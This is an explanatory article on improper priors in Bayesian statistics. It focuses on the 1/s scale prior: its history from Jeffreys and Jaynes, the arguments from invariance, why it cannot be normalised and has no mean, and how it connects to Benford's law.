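# Improper ignorance priors and the 1/s scale prior: why they cannot be normalised and how little they encode

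## What is an improper prior?

An improper prior is a weighting over the possible values of an unknown quantity whose total weight is infinite. Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about unknown quantities with probabilities and revises those probabilities as data come in. An improper prior is used there in place of a probability distribution, but it isn't one, because probabilities must add up to 1 and no rescaling can reduce an infinite total to 1. Statisticians use improper priors mostly when they know almost nothing about the quantity before seeing the data, or want to proceed as if they knew almost nothing. For a positive quantity s, the standard example is the weighting 1/s, which gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, so the range from 1 to 10 gets as much weight as the range from 10 to 100.

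Suppose a laboratory acquires an old balance without a manual. Its readings scatter around the true weight, and the technicians want to know the typical size s of its errors, in milligrams. They can measure an individual error by weighing an object of known weight. What they should conclude about s from one or two such errors depends partly on what they thought about s beforehand.

### Bayes' theorem

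The prior is the weighting of the possible values before anyone takes the data into account. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the unknown. The posterior is the weighting after the data. Bayes' theorem connects them:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For a small example, pretend that only two kinds of balance exist, fine ones with s = 1 mg and coarse ones with s = 10 mg, and that the technicians think the two equally probable. Errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s. The first test reading misses by more than 2 mg, which happens about 5% of the time with a fine balance and about 84% of the time with a coarse one. Then:

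- fine: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- coarse: 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.420

The two products add up to 0.445. Dividing each by that sum, a step called normalising, turns them into probabilities of about 0.06 and 0.94.

If the technicians had started with prior weights of 700 and 700 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, the products would have been 35 and 588, and normalising would again have given 0.06 and 0.94. A constant factor in the prior multiplies every product and their sum, so it cancels, and only the ratios between prior weights affect the posterior. An improper prior can therefore be used in the formula, because weights with an infinite total can still have definite ratios.

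### Densities, masses and totals

A real balance can have any positive s, so the technicians describe their prior with a density, a curve p(s) whose area over a range of values is the weight, or mass, of that range. If they spread the prior evenly between 0 and 20 mg, the density is 1/20 per milligram, and the range from 5 to 10 mg has a mass of 5 × 1/20 = 1/4. The density is not itself a probability. Switching to micrograms would change it to 1/20,000 per microgram but leave the mass of that range at 1/4.

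With densities, sums become integrals. For data x, Bayes' theorem takes the form that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, a recent introduction to the subject, give it:

p(s | x) = p(x | s) p(s) / ∫ p(x | s) p(s) ds.

The integral in the denominator normalises the posterior. Replacing p(s) with c·p(s) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, so c cancels, just as the 700 did.

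A prior is improper if the integral of its density over all possible values is infinite. If the integral is finite, the prior is proper, and dividing the density by the integral gives an ordinary probability distribution. *Introduction to Bayesian Analysis Procedures*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, gives the simplest example of an improper prior, a constant density over the whole real line.

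But Bayes' theorem integrates the prior times the likelihood. The likelihood is small for values that fit the data badly, and if it falls off fast enough, the product has a finite area even though the prior alone does not. The posterior is then an ordinary probability distribution. However, the SAS manual warns that an improper prior can also lead to an improper posterior.

### Location and scale

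The two standard improper priors are for two kinds of unknown, location parameters and scale parameters. A location parameter only shifts the distribution of the data. If the technicians weigh a stone of unknown weight μ, the reading x is μ plus an error, so the distribution of x − μ does not involve μ. A scale parameter only stretches the distribution. The typical error s is a scale parameter because the distribution of the balance's error divided by s does not involve s. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki give the example of a normal x with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, for which x/σ is normal with standard deviation 1, whatever σ is.

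The usual improper prior for a location parameter is a constant density over the whole line. If we have one reading x of the stone and, for simplicity, treat s as known, the posterior for μ is proportional to the likelihood, exp(−(x − μ)²/2s²), because the prior is constant. As a function of μ, this is a bell curve centred on x with area s√(2π). Because the area is finite, the posterior can be normalised, so a single reading turns the improper prior into a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation s.

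For a scale parameter the usual improper prior is 1/s, which one also writes as ds/s. Its density falls as s grows, and this can look like a preference for small errors. The masses give a different picture. Between two values a and b the mass is

∫ ds/s = ln b − ln a = ln(b/a),

which depends only on the ratio of b to a. The range from 1 to 10 mg has mass ln 10, about 2.30, and so do the ranges from 10 to 100 mg and from 0.001 to 0.01 mg. A flat prior in s would give the ranges 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1000 mg masses of 9, 90 and 900, so that each tenfold range outweighs the one below it ten times over.

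The 1/s prior gives equal mass to equal ratios of s, so it is flat in ln s. If u = ln s, then du = ds/s, so every unit step in u has the same weight, and u runs from −∞ to +∞. An error is s times a number z whose distribution does not depend on s, so the logarithm of the error's size is ln s plus the logarithm of the size of z. Changing s therefore only shifts the distribution of this logarithm, so ln s is a location parameter and 1/s is the flat prior for it.

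The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who did most to establish the 1/s prior, pointed out in *Theory of Probability* (1939; second edition 1948) that a technician who chooses a measuring instrument already knows something about s. The instrument has to read in steps smaller than the typical error and cover more than the likely range of the observations. If the balance reads in steps of 0.1 mg and takes at most a kilogram, s plausibly lies between 0.1 mg and a million milligrams. Cut off at those limits, the 1/s prior has a total of ln 10⁷, about 16.1. Dividing by this total gives a proper prior, the log-uniform distribution, with probability 1/7 for each of the seven tenfold ranges. Jeffreys held that the cut-offs make a negligible difference when the observed scatter lies well inside them. On that view, the 1/s prior is a convenient way to avoid specifying the limits.

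### From Laplace to Jeffreys

The earliest priors were flat. Thomas Bayes, in an essay published posthumously in 1763, and later Pierre-Simon Laplace used them for an unknown proportion, such as the share of one type in a population. A proportion lies between 0 and 1, so a flat prior on it is proper. Laplace also used flat priors in some problems of measurement. Carl Friedrich Gauss applied one to the standard error, which has no upper limit, so that prior is improper. Jeffreys thought that Gauss had found something unsatisfactory about it. According to Jeffreys, people then came to believe, on the authority of Bayes and Laplace, that a flat prior was compulsory in every problem. He compared this to believing that an oven that has once cooked roast beef can never cook anything else.

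The first known argument for the 1/s prior comes from the French work of Ernest Lhoste, who in 1923 developed priors meant to represent little or no information and derived posteriors for normal and binomial data. Broemeling (2003) recovered this work in *Studies in the history of probability and statistics XLVIII*, but Lhoste remains little known even in France. Jeffreys's main justification of the 1/s prior was that it keeps its form when s is replaced by a power of s. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) treat this argument as a repetition of Lhoste's in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, a reading guide to Jeffreys's book.

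Jeffreys came to the question from astronomy and seismology, where observers had long needed a theory of errors. In the chapter on errors in *Scientific Inference* (1931), he already recognised that the prior could not be normalised, but he continued anyway. As Robert and colleagues quote the passage, the integral could equal 1 only with a zero factor, unless very small and very large values were excluded.

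The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane addressed a related problem in a paper read in Cambridge in December 1931 and published in 1932. He wanted a more reasonable prior for a proportion p than the flat one, and the improper prior 1/(p(1 − p)) is now named after him. It is the 1/s prior applied to the odds p/(1 − p), which can take any positive value. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of the odds becomes Haldane's formula when written in terms of p. When p is very small, the formula is nearly 1/p. The name is somewhat unfair, because the same prior appeared in *Scientific Inference* eight months before Haldane's paper was published, as Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) found in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*.

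After a controversy with R. A. Fisher in 1933 and 1934, Jeffreys wrote *Theory of Probability*, a full-scale Bayesian treatment of statistics (Aldrich, 2005, *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys*). In it he gave two rules for choosing a prior for an unknown about which one has no information. If the unknown can take any value in a finite range, or any value from −∞ to +∞, its prior should be flat. If it can take any value from 0 to ∞, the prior of its logarithm should be flat. Over an infinite range, these priors have infinite totals. Jeffreys accepted this, arguing that the number representing certainty is a convention and may as well be ∞ as 1. Robert and colleagues reject this argument because a weighting with an infinite total is not a probability distribution, whatever one calls its total. They are right about the mathematics, but the objection matters less in practice because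 the formula for the posterior never uses the prior's total by itself.

### Uninformative, reference, default

Priors like these go by several names, which differ in how little information they imply the prior contains. "Uninformative" (or "noninformative") is the strongest, because it implies that the prior adds nothing to the data. The term is common in practice. For instance, a supplement to the international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* relies on "non-informative" priors for quantities on which a laboratory has data but no earlier knowledge. Even there, the choice of prior is not automatic, and *Non-informative priors in GUM Supplement 1* (2011) pointed out an inconsistency in the supplement's priors.

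Kass and Wasserman, in the standard review of the subject, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), avoid the word "ignorance" because they see no way to define it uniquely. In an example they take from the statistician Glenn Shafer, someone who knows nothing about the star Sirius might split the possibilities into "life" and "no life" and give each a probability of 1/2. The same person could equally well split them into "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", which would give life a probability of 1/3. Continuous unknowns raise the same problem, because a prior that is flat in s is not flat in ln s, yet someone ignorant of s is surely also ignorant of ln s.

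Kass and Wasserman prefer "reference prior", a term they trace to Jeffreys. By the 1950s he was describing the choice of a prior as something scientists could settle by international agreement, like a unit of measurement. When the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys replied, "but who needs a definition?" Kass and Wasserman take him to mean that a conventional rule is enough. However, José-Miguel Bernardo had already used "reference prior" for the priors that one particular rule produces. As Bernardo (2005) explains in *Reference Analysis*, his method is "objective" in the limited sense that the analysis depends only on the assumed model and the observed data. The term "default prior" implies the least. It means the prior an analyst uses when nobody has supplied a better one, regardless of how much information that prior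 carries.

The default prior for the technicians with their unfamiliar balance is 1/s. Its total is infinite, so before the first test reading it gives no probability that s is below 5 mg or any other figure. It also has no mean, so the technicians cannot say what typical error to expect. After one or two test readings, however, it usually gives them an ordinary probability distribution for s.

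## Why does ignorance of scale lead to the prior 1/s?

The technicians could have started from a flat prior instead of 1/s, but a prior that is flat in one description of a quantity is generally not flat in another, as with s and ln s. A flat prior seems the natural way to favour no value over another, and it follows the principle of indifference, an old rule for treating possibilities as equally probable when you have no reason to prefer one.

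### The wine and water puzzle

The best-known illustration is a puzzle that the mathematician Richard von Mises posed in 1928. In a recent version, a glass contains wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of wine to water, w, lies between 1/3 and 3. What is the probability that w is at most 2?

With a flat prior on w, the whole range has length 8/3 and the part up to 2 has length 5/3, so the probability that w is at most 2 is 5/8, or 0.625. We could equally well describe the mixture by the ratio of water to wine, v = 1/w, which also lies between 1/3 and 3. Then w is at most 2 exactly when v is at least 1/2. The range from 1/2 to 3 has length 5/2, so a flat prior on v gives a probability of (5/2)/(8/3) = 15/16, or about 0.94, although the mixture and our knowledge of it are the same.

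The log-uniform prior avoids the conflict. The range of w from 1/3 to 2 has mass ln 6 and the whole range has mass ln 9, so the probability is ln 6/ln 9, about 0.815. In terms of v, the same range runs from 1/2 to 3. The ratio of its ends is also 6, so the probability is the same.

Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, list other proposed answers: 5/6 from Jeffrey Mikkelson, 0.764 from Marc Burock and 15/16 from Gerville-Réache, along with Michael Deakin's conclusion that the question as posed allows anything from 1/2 to 1. Their own answer is 0.816, which is close to the log-uniform answer only by coincidence. They multiply the ratio by 3, so that it runs from 1 to 9, and give it an exponentially falling density. They set the rate of fall with Benford's law, the observation that in many data sets low leading digits are more common than high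 ones. They hold that the same density also serves for the ratio of water to wine. But if we use it there, the probability that w is at most 2 is 0.869, so the two ratios still give different answers, which is the problem they set out to remove.

A flat prior on the wine's share of the mixture, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4, gives Mikkelson's 5/6, and so does a flat prior on the water's share. Requiring the same answer when wine and water are swapped therefore does not single out the log-uniform prior. Changing how the concentrations are measured does distinguish it from the flat prior. *Probabilities as Measures of Information* criticises the puzzle because von Mises never specified this measurement. Measuring by weight instead of volume multiplies w by a constant, the density of wine relative to water. If wine were ten times as dense as water, a flat prior on its share by weight would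 give 0.92 instead of 0.83. The log-uniform answer would stay at 0.815, because the limits on w and the value 2 would all grow by the same factor.

So the puzzle is strong evidence against equating a flat prior with ignorance, but weak evidence for the log-uniform prior. To derive that prior, we need a reason to think that rescaling doesn't change what we know.

### Changing variables

The two flat priors in the puzzle disagree because they are different priors. Once we have chosen one, the rules of probability fix its form in every other description, since relabelling a range of values cannot alter its mass. If v is a one-to-one function of s, then

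density of v = density of s × |ds/dv|.

The factor |ds/dv| corrects for the stretching of the axis. In the puzzle, a flat prior on w becomes a prior on v with density proportional to 1/v², because dw/dv = −1/v². Integrating 1/v² from 1/2 to 3 gives 2 − 1/3 = 5/3, and integrating it over the full range gives 3 − 1/3 = 8/3. The probability that v lies between 1/2 and 3 is therefore 5/8, the same as before.

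The balance has the same ambiguity. Statisticians describe the spread of errors by either the standard deviation s or its square, the variance. If s lies between 0 and 20 mg, a flat prior on s gives a probability of 1/2 that s is below 10 mg. A flat prior on the variance, which runs from 0 to 400 mg², makes that probability 100/400, or 1/4. The technicians can't use the principle of indifference until they know whether to apply it to s or to the variance.

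### Two people with different units

To settle this, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that we be indifferent between problems instead of between values. He required that people with the same prior information assign the same prior. This requirement constrains the prior if we can find two problems that look different but are the same as far as our knowledge goes.

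Suppose that one technician records the balance's errors in milligrams and a colleague records the same errors in micrograms. Let a be the conversion factor, here 1000. An error x becomes x′ = ax and the scale s becomes s′ = as. The ratio x′/s′ equals x/s, so both of them face a likelihood of the same form. Call the first technician's prior density f and the colleague's g. Because they are talking about the same balance, they must give the same mass to the same range, so

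f(s) ds = g(s′) ds′.

Since ds′ = a ds, this means f(s) = a g(as). Now suppose that each of them knows only that the unknown is a scale. The two then have the same information about their respective numbers, and by Jaynes's demand f and g are the same function. Hence

f(s) = a f(as) for every positive a.

Setting s = 1 in the equation gives f(a) = f(1)/a. Because a can be any positive number, f(s) is a constant divided by s, which is the 1/s prior.

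Jaynes gives a second version with clocks. Events such as the clicks of a radiation counter arrive at random at an unknown rate λ, and two observers, Mr. X and Mr. X′, time them with watches that run at different speeds. An interval that Mr. X′ measures as t′ is t = qt′ for Mr. X. The expected number of events in the interval cannot depend on the watch, so λ′t′ = λt and λ′ = qλ. If q is 2, a rate of 3 per hour on Mr. X's watch is 6 per hour on Mr. X′'s. Neither observer knows anything about the time scale of the process, so the same reasoning gives f(λ) = q f(qλ), and the prior is 1/λ. Jaynes argues that any other prior would change form when the watch changed, which would imply a different state of knowledge.

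That last step assumes more than that people who use different units must agree. Two observers whose priors differ only by a constant factor will always draw the same conclusions, because the factor cancels. If we require agreement only up to a constant, every power of s is allowed, including the flat prior, since a prior that is flat in milligrams is also flat in micrograms. Jaynes's equation also requires the range "from 1 to 2" to have the same prior mass in every unit, so 1–2 milligrams must have the same prior mass as 1–2 centigrams. A flat prior gives the second range ten times the prior mass of the first. I think most readers will agree that someone who knew nothing about the scale would have no grounds for this difference, but that is a further judgement about ignorance.

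Jaynes also treated the argument as an idealisation. No problem on Earth stays the same when we change its scale from the size of an atom to that of the galaxy, so in practice a cannot take every positive value. The technicians can apply the equation only to rescalings that keep s well inside the limits of their balance. The equation and its solution still hold within those limits.

The result also depends on which changes one counts as leaving the problem the same. In Jaynes's full example, the location μ and the scale s are both unknown, and he lets both the origin and the unit vary. The prior is then flat in μ and proportional to 1/s. If only the unit may vary, the prior is 1/s times an arbitrary function of μ, because one has assumed nothing about the origin. Jaynes concluded that "complete ignorance" by itself is too vague to determine a prior. One has to list the transformations that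 turn the problem into an equivalent one. The wine and water puzzle comes with no such list, so the failure to solve it seems to be more a fault of the puzzle than of Jaynes's method, though critics such as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen have counted it against the method.

Given a suitable list, the method also works for unknowns that do not look like scales. For an unknown probability of success θ, Jaynes imagines a large population whose members hold different beliefs about θ, and gives them all the same new piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem multiplies everyone's odds θ/(1 − θ) by the same factor. He calls the population totally confused if this leaves the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged. The prior for the odds then satisfies the same equation as the prior for s, so it is 1/odds, which is equivalent to Haldane's prior for θ.

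### Powers of the scale

Jeffreys had reached 1/s by a different route, observing that scientists are often free to use either a quantity or some power of it. A rule for ignorance should not depend on that choice. *Theory of Probability* gives several examples of such choices. A law relating mass and volume can use the density or its reciprocal, the specific volume. Some experiments measure the charge e of the electron and others measure e². Scientists can express the spread of errors as the standard deviation σ or as the precision constant h = 1/(σ√2).

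Let t = sⁿ for some power n other than zero. Then ln t = n ln s, and therefore

dt/t = n ds/s.

The constant n cancels, so a 1/s prior on s is a 1/t prior on t. Applying the rule to the standard deviation therefore gives the same posterior as applying it to the variance. No other power of s behaves this way, because a prior sᵏ becomes a prior on t with exponent (k + 1)/n − 1, which equals k only if k = −1 or if n = 1, meaning no change at all. The two ratios in the wine puzzle are reciprocals (n = −1), so the log-uniform prior gave the same answer for both.

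Jeffreys called 1/s the only rule that is invariant for powers. That is true among densities that are powers of s, but the density 1/(s |ln s|) also keeps its form when we replace s by any power of it. This density has infinite mass around s = 1, which means one milligram or one gram depending on the unit, so no one ignorant of the scale could adopt it. Requiring the prior to have the same form in every unit, even only up to a constant factor, leaves only powers of s. Requiring it also to keep its form when we replace s by a power of it then leaves only 1/s.

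Robert and colleagues object that Jeffreys overlooked all the other ways to turn one positive quantity into another. For example, t = eˢ − 1 runs from 0 to ∞ as s does, but a 1/s prior on s gives t the density 1/((1 + t) ln(1 + t)), not 1/t. Applying Jeffreys's rule directly to t therefore contradicts applying it to s. Robert and colleagues grant that powers matter more to a physicist, because the square of a length has a meaningful unit and the arctangent of a length does not. Jeffreys knew that his rule was not consistent under every transformation. When it led him to Haldane's prior for a proportion, he did not treat the result as settled, since other transformations would have led to other priors.

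Jaynes had answered this kind of objection in 1968. No prior can keep its form under every change of parameter, and he saw no reason to want one that does. The prior's content, meaning the mass it gives each range of possibilities, should stay the same, and the change-of-variables formula ensures this. For t = eˢ − 1, the density 1/((1 + t) ln(1 + t)) has the same content as 1/s, though it looks odd. Jaynes used the transformations that leave the problem unchanged to decide which parameter should get the simple form. Rescaling the errors multiplies s by a constant, but changes t in a more complicated way.

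### Why a positive parameter is not enough

Jeffreys extended the 1/s rule to every unknown known only to lie between 0 and ∞, because he thought a separate rule for other cases would be an unnecessary postulate. Jaynes showed with a counterexample that the rule does not hold for all such unknowns.

Let μ be a location parameter with the usual flat prior, such as the amount by which the balance reads too high or too low when empty. Now define a new parameter θ by

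μ = θ − 1/θ, with θ positive.

As θ goes from 0 to ∞, μ goes from −∞ to +∞ and takes each value once, so the positive parameter θ carries exactly the same information as μ. But dμ = (1 + 1/θ²) dθ, so the flat prior on μ has density 1 + 1/θ² in terms of θ, not 1/θ. Under the flat prior on μ, the range of θ from 1 to 10 has mass 9.9 and the range from 10 to 100 has mass of about 90, while under 1/θ the two ranges would have equal mass.

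The justification for 1/s therefore depends on how s enters the distribution of the data. A positive number constructed from a location parameter does not enter it in the same way.

### The two ends of the range

*Theory of Probability* also argues for 1/s from physical dimensions. If s is a length or a weight and we know only that it is positive, the ratio of two probabilities must still be a pure number. This rules out a density such as sin s, because the sine of a length or weight is meaningless. A density such as e^(−s/c), where c is a fixed quantity of the same kind as s, would make sense, but it would give a definite probability that s is below c, and someone who knows nothing about s has no such quantity to refer to. That leaves only powers sᵏ, the same family of densities that change only by a constant factor when the units change.

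To choose k, Jeffreys compares the masses below and above some value, say 5 mg:

- If k is greater than −1, the mass below 5 mg is finite and the mass above it is infinite. For the flat prior, k = 0, the mass below is 5.
- If k is less than −1, the mass below is infinite and the mass above is finite. For k = −2, the mass above is 1/5.
- If k = −1, both masses are infinite.

The same holds for any other dividing value. Jeffreys reasoned that if k is above −1, we would have to be certain that s exceeds any value we name, and if k is below −1, that s is less than any value we name. Neither is consistent with knowing nothing about s. When k = −1, the ratio of the masses above and below the dividing value is indeterminate, and he took this to be what ignorance requires.

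Robert and colleagues call this argument indefensible, and they are right about the version Jeffreys stated, because it treats infinite masses as if they were probabilities. By the same reasoning, the 1/s prior makes it certain that s lies outside any finite range, such as 1 to 10 mg, because the range has finite mass and the total mass is infinite. Jeffreys replied to a similar objection that it would be a remarkable coincidence to find a wholly unknown quantity in an arbitrary finite range, and that a probability of zero does not mean impossibility. But one could use the same reply to defend the flat prior.

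The argument works better with finite limits. If we cut each prior off at the balance's limits of 0.1 mg and a million milligrams, the probability that s is below a gram is 0.1% under the flat prior and 99.99% under the prior with k = −2. Under the 1/s prior it is 4/7, or about 57%, because four of the seven tenfold ranges lie below a gram. As we move both limits outwards, the probability tends to 0 under the flat prior and to 1 under the k = −2 prior, whatever the limits' relative speeds. Under the 1/s prior the result depends on those speeds. It tends to 1/2 if the range grows equally fast in both directions on a logarithmic scale, and to 1/3 if it grows twice as fast upwards. Every power except −1 therefore concentrates the probability at one end of the range. The argument for 1/s assumes that the prior is a power of s, and that favouring one end counts as information.

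### Jeffreys's general rule

The arguments so far apply to scales and their powers. Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, proposed a rule that works under any smooth change of parameter. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sensitively the distribution of the data responds to a small change in the unknown:

I(s) = E[(∂ ln p(x | s)/∂s)²].

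Here E is the average over the data that a given s would produce. For a single unknown, the rule makes the prior proportional to √I(s). If we describe the unknown by t instead of s, the chain rule gives I(t) = I(s)(ds/dt)², so √I(t) = √I(s) |ds/dt|. This is the change-of-variables formula for probability densities, so applying the rule to t gives the same prior as applying it to s and then converting, even for t = eˢ − 1.

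For the balance, an error x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, so apart from a constant

ln p(x | s) = −ln s − x²/(2s²).

The derivative with respect to s is −1/s + x²/s³. Writing z = x/s, this is (z² − 1)/s. Since z is a standard normal variable, the average of z² is 1 and the average of z⁴ is 3, so the average of (z² − 1)² is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Hence

I(s) = 2/s² and √I(s) = √2/s,

and after dropping the constant we have 1/s. The bell curve is not essential. For any smooth distribution that s merely stretches, the derivative is 1/s times a function of z alone, so the information is a constant divided by s². Only the constant depends on the shape of the distribution.

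Jeffreys arrived at the Fisher information by asking how far apart two distributions are. As Robert and colleagues explain, for a small change in the parameter, one standard measure of this distance is approximately the information times the square of the change. For the balance, the distance between the distributions with s = 1 mg and s = 1.1 mg is about 0.018, the same as between those with 10 mg and 11 mg. Between 10 mg and 10.1 mg it is about 0.0002. How easily two values of s can be distinguished from the data therefore depends on their ratio, and the rule gives equal mass to small ranges whose endpoints are equally easy to distinguish.

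However, invariance alone does not establish the rule. Kass and Wasserman point out that other priors are also invariant, and Robert and colleagues find little motivation for the rule in Jeffreys's book beyond invariance and consistency. The rule also requires a likelihood that is differentiable in the unknown parameter, but Jaynes's argument does not. When the location is also unknown, the rule gives 1/s² unless one applies it to the scale separately, as Jeffreys did.

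The rule also requires assuming that the prior may depend on the experiment. If an observer of the radiation counter records the waiting time until the next click, the information about the rate λ is 1/λ², and the rule gives the prior 1/λ. If the observer instead counts the clicks in a fixed time T, the information is T/λ, and the rule gives 1/√λ, even though the counter and the observer's ignorance of its rate are the same. Jaynes's argument gives 1/λ in both cases, because the prior depends only on the observers' ignorance of the time scale and not on what they plan to record.

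## Why can the 1/s prior not be normalised, and why has it no mean?

Jaynes's argument leads to 1/s because no other prior gives a range such as "from 1 to 2" the same mass in every unit. That property also makes the total mass infinite. Every decade (a range whose upper end is ten times its lower end) has a mass of ln 10, or about 2.30. There is no last decade, so the mass above 1 mg is infinite. Below 1 mg the decades get narrower but never reach zero, so the mass there is infinite too. Setting only an upper or a lower limit on s therefore doesn't make the total finite. For example, knowing that the balance takes at most a kilogram puts a ceiling on s, but the mass between zero and a kilogram is still infinite.

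To normalise the prior, we would have to multiply it by a constant that makes the total 1, but any positive constant leaves the total infinite. The zero factor that Jeffreys mentioned in 1931 would give every finite range a probability of zero. He later proposed letting ∞ stand for certainty, which keeps the ratios between finite ranges definite. Robert and colleagues object that this severely restricts the theory, because every event involving an infinite range then gets the value ∞. For example, "s is above 1 mg" and "s is above a kilogram" would get the same value, although the second implies the first but not vice versa.

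### No distribution is unchanged by rescaling

The standard axioms of probability rule out any distribution that treats all scales alike and has a total of 1. They include countable additivity, which means that if we divide a range into separate pieces, even an endless list of them, the probabilities of the pieces add up to the probability of the whole.

Suppose a probability distribution on the positive numbers stays the same when we multiply every value by any positive constant. Multiplying by 10 turns the range 1–10 into 10–100, so the two ranges have the same probability, p, and so does every other decade. The decades do not overlap and together they cover all the positive numbers, so their probabilities must add up to 1. But they add up to 0 if p is zero and to infinity if p is positive, so no such distribution exists.

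*The Significant-Digit Phenomenon* (Hill, 1995) gives a shorter proof, which Hill credits to the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Under such a distribution, the range from 0 to b must have the same probability for every positive b. That probability would have to be both 0, because the range shrinks to nothing as b approaches 0, and 1, because the range comes to include every positive number as b grows.

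Neither proof uses the density 1/s, so choosing a different formula would not avoid the result. Both proofs do require countable additivity. Jech (1992), in *The Logarithmic Distribution of Leading Digits and Finitely Additive Measures*, points out that probabilities required only to be finitely additive can be unchanged by rescaling.

Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, concludes that complete indifference to scale is impossible, because a proper prior must at least disfavour extremely small and extremely large scales. Consider the density

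1 / (π s (1 + (ln s)²)),

which is 1/s times a factor that falls slowly in both directions. Its total is 1. It gives the range from 1 to 10 mg a probability of 37%, the range from 10 to 100 mg 6%, and the range from one to ten kilograms 0.3%. Its median is 1 mg. A colleague who applied the same formula in micrograms would get a median of 1 microgram, so the formula cannot represent the knowledge of someone who has no idea of the scale.

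### What the prior leaves undefined

The probability of a range is its mass divided by the total mass. The 1/s prior has infinite total mass, so it gives no usable probability that s lies between 1 and 10 mg. Every positive value has infinite mass on both sides, so 1 mg is no more the middle than 1 kg, and the prior has no median. For the same reason, it has no other percentiles. Before their first test reading, the technicians therefore cannot state a range that contains s with 90% probability.

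The mean fails in a slightly different way. To calculate it, we multiply each value by its density and integrate, which gives

∫ s × (1/s) ds = ∫ ds.

Between a and b this integral is b − a. Everything below 1 mg contributes 1 in total, so the lower end converges. The decades above 1 mg contribute 9, 90, 900 and so on, so the integral as a whole diverges.

The integral for the mean also diverges for some proper distributions, such as the one whose density has the factor 1 + (ln s)². With 1/s, however, we would still have to divide that integral by the total mass, which is infinite as well, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value.

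The ratios between the masses of finite ranges are still well defined. The range from 1 to 100 mg has a mass of ln 100, or 4.61, which is twice the mass of the range from 1 to 10 mg. These ratios give probabilities once the technicians know that s lies in a finite range with a lower limit above zero. If they found the balance's manual and learned from it that s, the typical error, was between 1 and 100 mg, the probability that s is below 10 mg would be 1/2. The median would be 10 mg and the mean 99/4.61, or about 21.5 mg.

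### Cutting off the ends

With a lower limit a and an upper limit b, the 1/s prior becomes the log-uniform distribution, whose density is 1/(s ln(b/a)). It has a median and a mean:

median = √(ab), mean = (b − a)/ln(b/a).

With limits of 1 and 10⁶ mg, each of the six decades has probability 1/6. The median is 1,000 mg, but the mean is about 72,400 mg, and only 19% of the probability lies above it. The highest decade, from 10⁵ to 10⁶ mg, supplies 90% of the mean. Other limits give very different figures:

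| Limits (mg) | Probability of each decade | Median (mg) | Mean (mg) | Probability above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10⁶ | 1/6 | 1,000 | 72,400 | 19% |
| 1 to 10¹² | 1/12 | 10⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 12% |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ | 1/12 | 1 | 36,200 | 12% |
| 0.1 to 10⁶ | 1/7 | 316 | 62,000 | 17% |

Raising the upper limit from 10⁶ to 10¹² mg multiplies the mean by 500,000, while lowering the lower limit by a factor of a million only halves it. Either change moves the median by a factor of 1,000.

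The last row of the table uses the limits of the technicians' balance, 0.1 mg and a kilogram. From the mean of that distribution, they would expect a typical error of 62 grams. If the balance could weigh up to 10 kilograms instead, the mean would be about 543 grams, although they would know no more about its accuracy. So the mean of a log-uniform distribution depends mostly on the chosen upper limit. As the range widens, the mean also becomes less typical of the distribution, because the probability above it shrinks towards zero.

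Whether the mean grows without bound as the range widens depends on how the limits move. If the upper limit is 1,000 mg and the lower limit is 1,000 × e⁻²⁰⁰ mg, or about 10⁻⁸⁴ mg, the mean is 1,000/200 = 5 mg. We can keep raising the upper limit and lowering the lower one so that the mean stays at 5 mg while the range expands to include every positive number. No balance has limits like these, but they show that the 1/s prior has no mean, not even an infinite one.

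The probability of a range between two fixed positive values does have a limit, but the limit is always zero, so it is useless. If the prior is cut off at 10^(−N) and 10^N, it covers 2N decades, each with probability 1/(2N). That is 1/6 when N is 3 and 1% when N is 50. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) shows more generally that whenever a sequence of proper priors approaches an improper one, the probability moves outside every such range.

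The proper priors have the same shape as 1/s, since multiplying the log-uniform density by 2N ln 10 gives exactly 1/s between the bounds. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) treats an improper prior as a limit of proper ones in this sense. Ignoring constant factors, as the paper does, makes the limit unique, but the limit doesn't determine how much probability escapes towards zero and how much towards infinity. The probability that s is below a gram can therefore tend to 1/2 or to 1/3, as it did earlier, while the proper priors approach the same 1/s prior.

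Before any data are observed, every probability, quantile and mean in the table depends on the cut-offs as much as on the 1/s form. Once there are data, the effect of the cut-offs on the conclusions depends on those data and the likelihood.

### Leading digits

Some statements about s keep a definite probability however far apart the limits are, and the best-known of them concern its leading digit. The values that start with 1 lie between 1 and 2 mg, between 10 and 20 mg, between 0.1 and 0.2 mg, and so on. In each decade they have a mass of ln 2 out of ln 10, or 30.1%. The values that start with the digit d run from d to d + 1 times a power of ten, so their share of each decade is

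ln((d + 1)/d) / ln 10 = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

The probability is 17.6% for a first digit of 2, 12.5% for 3 and 4.6% for 9. The formula is Benford's law, which Parker and Jeynes used in their answer to the wine and water puzzle.

Since the share is the same in every decade, the amount of probability in each decade doesn't matter, and a single decade is enough. *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (Berger and Hill, 2019) lists as a common error the belief that data must span several orders of magnitude to obey the law, since a log-uniform quantity between 1 and 10 obeys it exactly. If the limits are not a whole number of decades apart, the digits can deviate from the law. For instance, a log-uniform s between 1 and 20 mg starts with 1 with probability 46%. But the deviation disappears as the range widens, however fast one limit moves relative to the other. We can therefore sensibly attach a leading-digit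 distribution to the 1/s prior, but not a mean or a median.

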